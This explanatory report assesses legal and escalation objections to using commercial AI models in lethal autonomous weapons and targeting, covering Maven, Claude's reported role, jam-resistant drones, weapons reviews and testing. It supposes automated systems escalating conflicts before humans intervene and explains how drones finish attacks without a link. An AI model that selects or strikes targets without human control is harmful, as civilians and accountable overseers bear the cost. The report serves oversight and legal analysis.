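# Lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight: judging the legal and escalation arguments against early use of commercial AI

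## The two arguments and the terms needed to judge them

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have had simple kinds for decades, such as landmines and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles closing on a ship. More recently, they have begun to find, choose and strike targets with the help of AI models that private companies built for the general market.

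Critics object to early use of these models on two grounds. The legal objection is that an armed force that relies on a model before anyone has shown it fit for the task risks breaking international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought (also called the law of armed conflict). The other objection is about escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Critics argue that fast and unpredictable machines could turn a crisis into a war that no side intended.

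A legal adviser, procurement official or supplier usually has to decide whether this armed force may use this model, in this weapon, for this purpose, now, rather than whether AI belongs in war at all. Changing any of these details can change the answer. Software that recognises warships on open water may do badly with trucks in a town, and next year's version may do better or worse at both. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the word "AI" from military debates where possible, because a sound criticism of one kind of system often fails when applied to another.

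### Weapons, decision support and commercial models

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses a similar definition. Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar echo, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle.

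Neither definition mentions AI, so mines fall under both. Lundgren and Wood find such definitions too broad for most purposes, though useful for basic norms. In September 2026, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Weapons Convention) agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that normally waits for an operator's approval still counts if it has a mode that lets it kill without approval.

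A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, while a person decides whether to strike. These systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand. Wood and colleagues describe newer ones as learning from data to pick out tanks in video or sort intercepted calls. The ICRC excludes decision support from its analysis of autonomous weapons, so its conclusions about those weapons do not automatically apply to decision-support systems.

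A commercial AI model is a general-purpose model that a private company builds for many customers and supplies to a military. Many are language models, which learn from text and answer, plan or act in response to written instructions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, the model made by his company, Anthropic. These uses inform decisions and do not release a weapon, though some come close to choosing a target. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect the newest models to augment existing military tools and note that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies.

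### One strike, step by step

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. A hypothetical example shows where an AI model can be used in this cycle.

A brigade keeps losing supply trucks to a mobile rocket launcher. A surveillance drone films a long vehicle under trees outside a village (finding). Image-recognition software labels the vehicle a launcher, and an analyst compares the pictures with radio messages that a language model has translated and summarised (identifying). The commander sees a farmhouse sixty metres away, picks a smaller warhead, waits for a tractor to leave and gives the order (approving). An armed drone flies into the vehicle (striking). Another drone films the wreck, and the analyst records whether it was a launcher (assessing). The image-recognition software and the language model both served as decision support.

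Now suppose the enemy jams the radio link, so the armed drone can neither send pictures nor receive orders. The brigade loads it with a target profile for launchers, limits its search to two hours within an area of ten kilometres by ten, and sends it off. The recognition software may be the same, but the commander now gives approval before anyone has seen the vehicle, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon system. As the ICRC says of such weapons generally, its users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

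If the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, the analyst in the first version has a chance to notice, while the second version has no one in that position. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for security services that use an opaque recognition system: as long as a person has to choose the next step, that person can stop an unforeseen error from doing further harm. This safeguard works only if the analyst looks, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken it.

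### What the law requires of an attack

Three rules govern every attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces them to Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
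- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive against the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

In the first version of the strike, the commander applies all three rules to one vehicle beside one farmhouse. In the second, the commander has to apply them before launch to every vehicle the drone might strike within a hundred square kilometres.

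### The legal argument

That difficulty is the core of the case against early use, which runs as follows:

1. The law requires people to judge each attack by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and they stay accountable for the judgement.
2. With an autonomous weapon system, they must make that judgement at activation, for every strike that could reasonably follow.
3. They can do so only if they can predict what the weapon will strike, and with what effects, under the conditions of use.
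4. Nobody has yet shown that commercial AI models select targets reliably and predictably enough for this.
5. Until somebody does, a person must keep control over the choice of targets and the use of force.

Lawyers can dispute the second premise. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, but acknowledges that others define the start and extent of an attack differently. It is stricter on the third premise, holding that using a weapon whose design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output amounts to blind firing, which is unlawful for any armed force. The fourth premise is a factual claim about particular models at a particular date, and most of the evidence has to address it.

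The conclusion also allows more than one way to comply. Human control means a person's ability to understand, limit, approve and stop a use of force, though governments dispute the exact wording. A commander can exercise it by approving each target or by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The ICRC reports that armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. A commercial model in a weapon of that kind would raise a much smaller legal problem than the same model in a weapon that seeks out people in a city.

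### The escalation argument

In a position paper of March 2026, the ICRC listed the danger of escalation alongside the difficulty of complying with the law. The reasoning is separate, however, and it concerns relations between states more than the single strike:

1. Automation can shorten the time that people have to check a warning and think before they respond.
2. Opaque models can behave in ways that neither their own commanders nor the adversary foresaw.
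3. When systems on opposing sides react to one another, the exchange can build on itself before a person steps in.
4. In a crisis, a government may take a machine's error for a deliberate act and answer it.
5. Wider use of such models therefore raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation that no side intended.

For the third premise, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a comparison with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to each other and drive prices down very quickly. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often opposing weapons would behave this way. The history of arms control supports the second premise. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors could measure neutrons to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical. Experts have no accepted method of that sort for verifying how an AI model will behave, so a rival government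 has to guess.

The first premise could count for or against the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which sets out much of this argument, grants that AI may also improve detection and analysis. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, said AI tools had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. A military staff could use the time saved to check the target again or to strike sooner. Cooper spoke of deciding faster than the enemy can react, which suggests striking sooner, but he also said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

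An assessor has to judge the legal and escalation arguments separately, because a system may be open to only one of the objections. A naval drone that correctly identifies and sinks an enemy warship in a limited conflict may break none of the three rules and still widen the war. The escalation argument also applies to decision support, since a person who hastily approves bad advice can start the same chain of responses.

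### What "premature" claims

Calling a use premature means claiming that a standard of proof exists, that evidence could in principle meet it, and that nobody has yet produced that evidence. Amodei made this kind of claim in February 2026, when he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but that "today" the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. He also said that the weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. He named no test or error rate that would change his answer. Because he was judging the systems available at the time, the question has to be reconsidered for each later model.

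The law supplies part of the standard but does not set an acceptable error rate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review before use to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC reads the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature as requiring that an autonomous weapon be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Applying this to the drone in the example requires testing how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher in that kind of woodland, in rain, against an enemy who sets out decoys, and deciding what error rate is tolerable. Scores from civilian use are not enough, because an enemy, unlike most customers, tries to deceive the system.

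Supporters of autonomy add that autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers, who also make mistakes. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who argued in 2005 that machines feel no fear, do not forget their orders and would do a better job than humans. This is a serious point about where to set the standard, but the machines' performance still needs to be measured.

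Other objections would remain however much the model improved. In his statement, Amodei opposes mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable model would only make that surveillance worse. Similarly, people who hold that no machine should decide whether a person dies would object even to a perfectly accurate one.

Some objections are harder to classify. The ICRC argues that numerical values in a target profile cannot capture judgements such as whether a soldier is surrendering. This is persuasive for a weapon that matches shapes and heat signatures. A defender of language models could reply that such models do not use a fixed profile and may come to handle context better, in which case the objection would be that their use is premature. The ICRC's other reason, that the law requires humans to make these judgements, would still apply.

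### Who holds which position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign groups want binding limits. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the expert group's draft of prohibitions and regulations or a stronger one. Stop Killer Robots puts the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

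Some companies set limits through their contracts. Anthropic supplies the Pentagon but has kept fully autonomous weapons out of its agreements, a condition the Pentagon rejected. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell asked to use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes" and denied that the Pentagon wants to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

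The US and Russian governments opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty at Geneva in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia's delegate had already told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Some lawyers, such as Charles Trumbull in his 2020 article *Autonomous weapons: How existing law can regulate future weapons*, also hold that existing law suffices, though they do not necessarily share the view that the weapons could reduce harm. The ICRC agrees with these lawyers that current law already binds the weapons and forbids some of them, but disagrees that commanders and developers can tell which ones are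 forbidden unless there are new rules.

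## Finding where the model sits between sensor and strike

An assessor has to know what the model in a system does before applying either argument to it. A product described as "AI targeting" may contain several models that do unrelated jobs, alongside software that uses no AI.

An assessor can find where a model sits by following a piece of information from the sensor to the strike. Wherever a model handles it, the assessor records the model's input and output, what would happen if the output were wrong, and who could notice the error. The last entry needs the most care, because people can check a model only if they have evidence that did not come from it. For example, a commander who receives only the label "launcher" can't check it against the drone video, as an analyst who has both could.

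The table applies this to the example of the rocket launcher outside the village.

| Function | What a model error could do | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Leave out a message saying that the launcher has moved | An analyst who reads the original messages |
| Detecting objects | Label a timber lorry a launcher, or miss the launcher | An analyst who looks at the pictures |
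| Ranking targets | Put a doubtful target first and bury a better one | Staff who know the reasons for the order and can see the whole list |
| Matching weapons to targets | Propose too large a warhead for a target near a farmhouse | The weapons specialist, the legal adviser or the commander |
| Drafting plans | Copy an earlier mistake into the orders, or time the strike for when the tractor is there | Planning staff and the commander, before the orders go out |
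| Guiding a munition | Steer the weapon into the wrong vehicle | An operator, if the link works and the weapon can still turn away |
| Releasing force | Attack something that no person approved | A supervisor who can abort in time; otherwise nobody |

Errors in the upper rows go through more people before a strike, but each person may assume that someone else has checked. A ranking error is especially hard to spot because there is no photograph to compare it with, and staff may never look at targets near the bottom of the list.

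*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes software that gathers and displays battlefield data from software that suggests courses of action. The second kind influences which options a commander considers.

The US targeting process puts people at most of these points. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists the steps as Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes them. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. The assessor has to find out which of these people still do the work themselves and which now review a model's output.

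### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for targeting, covers much of the table. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to search drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

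Maven puts data from many sources on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 of them. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

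The image-recognition models are older, and engineers often train or adjust them on pictures from the field where they will be used. Language models came later, through a layer Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to documents CSIS reviewed, one tool analyses uploaded files, another provides assistants that answer questions, and a third lets staff build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

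In Maven, language models summarise intelligence and probably help to draft plans, image recognition detects objects, and a recommendation algorithm matches forces to targets. It is less clear which component ranks the targets. CSIS describes no role for Maven in guiding munitions, and a person gives the order to strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* says that some of Maven's components involve no AI, though it describes its account of the system's structure as somewhat speculative.

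The published figures on Maven's benefits mostly concern speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq invasion. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had made it another five times faster. These figures don't measure how often Maven's detections or recommendations are wrong.

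There is less evidence on civilian harm, and it is less favourable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia. It reported that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The increase alone does not show that the software caused it, and the early tools differed from today's Maven. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat faster targeting as proof of more careful targeting.

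### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. DefenseScoop reported that the total had passed 5,500 by 11 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence targets. That averages about 340 targets a day.

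CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. But US planners build databases of potential targets before a conflict begins, so many of the first day's targets probably came from earlier work. The total therefore doesn't measure how quickly anyone found or checked them.

Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. "Helped" could mean that Maven found a target, proposed a weapon for it or merely displayed it on a map. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

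Officials have also said openly that people made the decisions. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported that Admiral Cooper repeated his earlier assurance at a Pentagon briefing in April: "Humans are always in the loop in this process." Pentagon policy also requires people to select every target, according to Defense One.

According to those statements, a person is at the last row of the map. To judge how much protection that gave, an assessor would need to know what evidence each approver saw and how long they had to examine it. An approver can also miss an error made much earlier in the process, as apparently happened when a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day.

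### What Claude did in Maven

Reports agree that the military used Claude in Maven but disagree about its tasks. The most dramatic descriptions have the weakest sourcing.

Named officials and company documents support a fairly modest account of the model's role. Stanley said in March that replacing the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed the same month that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. The documents that CSIS reviewed describe the language-model tools, and CSIS identifies Claude as the model that had powered them. Use also varied between services. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan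 and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Claims that Claude helped to choose targets come from other sources. Hvylya, relaying *The Washington Post*, reported that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its report quotes an unnamed source on how much Maven and Claude together sped up planning. Klare also writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists, but names no source for this.

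Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes Claude's role differently. In this account, Claude coordinates Maven's other models and serves as a sophisticated interface, but does not directly recommend targets. Maven's data-fusion and damage-assessment functions are older than language models, so it could run without Claude. Joshi is a named journalist, but his account is not official confirmation either.

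The two versions may be closer than they look. Suppose an officer asks Claude for the most important radar sites in a province, and Claude queries Maven's databases and returns an ordered list. One reporter could describe that as ranking targets and another as an interface. An assessor would want the record of such a request to see whether the order came from a database field that a person had filled in or from Claude's judgement. Claude's role in summarising and analysing intelligence is well supported, but its role in ranking targets remains a serious, unconfirmed report until such records are public.

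The date of Claude's removal is disputed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Several sources told the BBC that the military used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's story (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts can be true if the later use was outside Maven, because Michael said the wider move off Anthropic was only about 90 per cent complete. Anyone investigating a particular strike would therefore need the system's logs to find out which model was running.

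### How commercial models entered US defence work

Palantir had a head start as Maven's main contractor. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). That November Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic became the first leading AI company with a model on them.

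Other suppliers soon followed. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for military planning, also in November 2024. Thunderforge came in March 2025. It is a project by Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril to draft operational plans and test them in simulated wars. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were also to develop AI workflows for national security missions. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had by then removed bans on military use from their policies.

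In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million personnel access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model offered, and the dispute over Anthropic's contract limits ended a plan to add Claude. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An appeals court rejected the company's challenge to one of the Pentagon's measures in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

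The Pentagon then turned to more suppliers, announcing agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. Not all eight were necessarily supplying models yet. Some had contracts while others were still settling details, according to a spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and several mainly provide chips or cloud computing.

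Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The best evidence on Maven's current suppliers is Michael's statement in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

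Popularity and speed are poor evidence that a replacement model is safe. A new model can make different mistakes from the old one even if the screen looks the same, so each replacement requires rechecking the rows of the map it affects. Outsiders may struggle to find the official who could answer their questions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November 2026 to confirm who directed the Maven programme.

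### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

The war in Ukraine has driven automation at the strike end, where software guides the munition. Pilots there fly many of the small attack drones by watching live video and sending commands over a radio link. Both armies jam those links, and jamming the commands works best when the drone is close to its target.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a jammer on a truck transmits at the same power as a drone pilot's radio. When the drone is 100 metres from the truck and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal reaches it 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings can weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends. The pilot may therefore lose control in the last seconds, when accurate steering matters most.

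Some drones carry a small image-recognition or tracking model so that they can continue an attack after losing the link to the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then finds that vehicle in each new video frame and steers towards it. If the tracker switches to a passing car after the link fails, the pilot cannot see or correct the mistake.

A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system if a person chose the vehicle and the software only follows it, but it becomes one if, after losing the link, it searches for another vehicle and attacks without human approval. A software change may be enough to turn the first into the second, which is why the capability-based definition discussed in Geneva matters for these weapons.

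Jamming gives armies a reason to make each move in that direction. As the enemy's jammers improve, drones that depend on a pilot fail more often, while those that can steer themselves keep working. If a marked vehicle has moved or hidden, steering towards it is no longer enough, and a drone that can find a new target becomes more attractive. Both armies have also used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

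### Decision support outside the definitions

Maven can shape much of a strike without being an autonomous weapon. A model may detect the target, summarise the intelligence about it and help draft the plan, while an algorithm proposes the aircraft. As long as a person then selects the target and orders the attack, the system falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian drone's tracker performs only one function but is much closer to the legal boundary. Drinkall warns that people debating lethal autonomy may overlook the language models already entering military decision-making.

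Promises by companies and governments leave the same gap. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, but the military still used Claude for decision support during the Iran campaign, and Amodei had listed operational planning among Claude's accepted uses. The Pentagon's assurance that it does not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement is also compatible with Maven.

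If the definition of autonomous weapons covered all decision support, a rule written for those weapons could also apply to the software armed forces have long used to estimate blast damage and likely civilian harm. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution avoid this problem because they apply to the attack, regardless of the software used beforehand. A commander who acts on Maven's recommendation has the same duty to verify the target as one working from a paper map.

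## Reviewing whether the weapon is lawful before it is fielded

Once an assessor knows what each model does, a lawyer has to decide whether the armed force may field the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Because this includes weapons that a state buys, a buyer cannot rely solely on the manufacturer's assurance or another government's review. Article 36 sets out no procedure, and states do not have to publish their findings.

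More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel and Iran have not joined either, so Article 36 bound none of the main parties to the 2026 war.

The Pentagon has nevertheless required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before diplomats adopted the Protocol. Other treaties and customary law forbid the United States to use certain weapons, and it can hardly obey those bans without checking a weapon before troops receive it. But the government could rewrite its review procedure without breaking Article 36, although the bans would still bind it.

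### From description to conditions of use

The army might want to replace the recognition software on the drone that has no radio link while it searches for rocket launchers. The replacement would be a commercial model that interprets pictures and follows written instructions, so a soldier could type in what the drone should attack.

The reviewer first describes the weapon, including its warhead, sensors and exact model version, and the targets, terrain and time limit of its normal use. A review has to cover expected uses but not every conceivable misuse, so the result can depend on this description. A drone for attacking launchers in uninhabited woodland raises fewer problems than one for attacking military vehicles anywhere.

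The review next checks whether a specific rule bans the weapon. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, but international law prohibits poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind, and any weapon of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. Many states have also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. These rules mostly concern what a warhead does to people, so the choice of AI model rarely matters. It could matter if the drone were able to land beside a road and explode when a person came near, because the drone might then count as an anti-personnel mine.

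The reviewer then asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that passes this check can still be used unlawfully. A drone may reliably find launchers in a forest, but a commander who sends it over a crowded market may still break the law. The reviewer can judge an ordinary shell mostly by its accuracy and blast radius, but judging this drone requires test results that show what its model recognises.

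Suppose the drone flies past civilian lorries in 300 trials and attacks none. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The result makes an error rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but it does not rule out half a per cent, which would produce 300 clean trials about 22 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials give about 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the battlefield, but smoke, snow and decoys may create scenes there that the testers never staged.

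Finally, the reviewer can attach conditions to the approval. It might allow the drone to attack only launchers, only outside towns, and only with the tested model and instruction. If the army tested the drone only in summer, the approval can exclude use in snow. If no workable conditions would make the weapon's normal use lawful, the reviewer has to reject it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

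The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) adds rules on testing and senior approval to the US legal review. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for later changes that call for more testing.

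The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, so the officials who approve the weapon decide what level is acceptable.

Before formal development, the weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the first approval and a full one before the second. The officials also check that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

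Several kinds of weapon skip the senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that strike objects, not people, to defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

A drone that follows the vehicle its pilot marked would be exempt as semi-autonomous. The launcher-hunting drone would not, because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a target that an operator has selected, but not a type of vehicle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm could then hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

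The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality, so urgency alone does not justify skipping either.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the procedure, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Little public evidence shows how strictly the Pentagon applies the procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were unwilling to discuss reviews under the revised version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations. NOTUS's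 *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing.

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, from the summer of 2026, still gives January 2023 as the date of the last update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. A draft by Lundgren and Wood dated 3 November still uses the 2023 text for the Pentagon's definition. This suggests that the Pentagon had not published a replacement by then, but the evidence is indirect, and a legal adviser should ask the Pentagon which version is in force.

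### What makes a commercial model hard to review

Companies seldom disclose all the data they used to train a general-purpose model, so the reviewer of the launcher drone may not know whether the model learned from thousands of pictures of launchers in woodland or from a few photographs of parades. The test pictures may even have been in the training data, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization.

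More access would help, but the supplier decides how much to give. Wei and Shu (2026) warn in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a military that sees only the supplier's documents and interface may be unable to reconstruct why the model produced or withheld an answer. Gupta and Reddie (2026) add in *The LLM Mirage* that companies can shape what outside evaluators examine when they control the evaluators' access.

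Written instructions also make testing harder, because a model told to attack rocket launchers may choose different vehicles than one told to attack anything that could be launching rockets. Testing ten wordings in six kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain means covering 300 combinations, which takes 90,000 trials at 300 trials each. Running that many trials on stored pictures costs little, but running them with a flying drone would be expensive.

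The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses. The maker of a general-purpose model may never have considered weapons, so the army has to define the use itself and gather evidence that the model works for it. A good record at summarising intelligence reports, for example, does not show that the model can tell a launcher from a timber lorry.

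The supplier may then replace the model. Wei and Shu call this problem "version drift". Even an update that improves the model overall can change the kinds of error it makes or the requests it refuses. Lundgren and Wood argue that systems that keep learning during their missions almost certainly cannot go through the testing that a military needs before fielding them. Most commercial language models avoid this second problem because their internal settings stay fixed between versions, although stored notes from earlier tasks can still affect their answers.

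An army can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing a smaller model. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and runs them on modest hardware. If an army trains such a model itself, its reviewers can inspect the training pictures and control the updates. A commercial model would have to perform much better at the task to justify the harder review.

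### When the supplier sends an update

Suppose the reviewer approved the launcher drone for use in all seasons, with version 1 of the commercial model. A year later the supplier offers version 2 and says it is more accurate. The army runs both versions on the same 2,000 pictures of civilian lorries and counts how often each mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

| Pictures | Version 1 errors | Version 2 errors |
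|---|---|---|
| 1,800 without snow | 36 (2%) | 8 (0.4%) |
| 200 with snow | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| All 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 20 (1%) |

Version 2 makes half as many errors overall but three times as many in snow. If the army expects to fight through the winter, the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether the old approval still holds.

Directive 3000.09 would require lawyers to review an intended modification of the weapon and testers to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The weapon would also need new approval from senior officials if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those they had approved, but the directive sets no threshold for "substantially".

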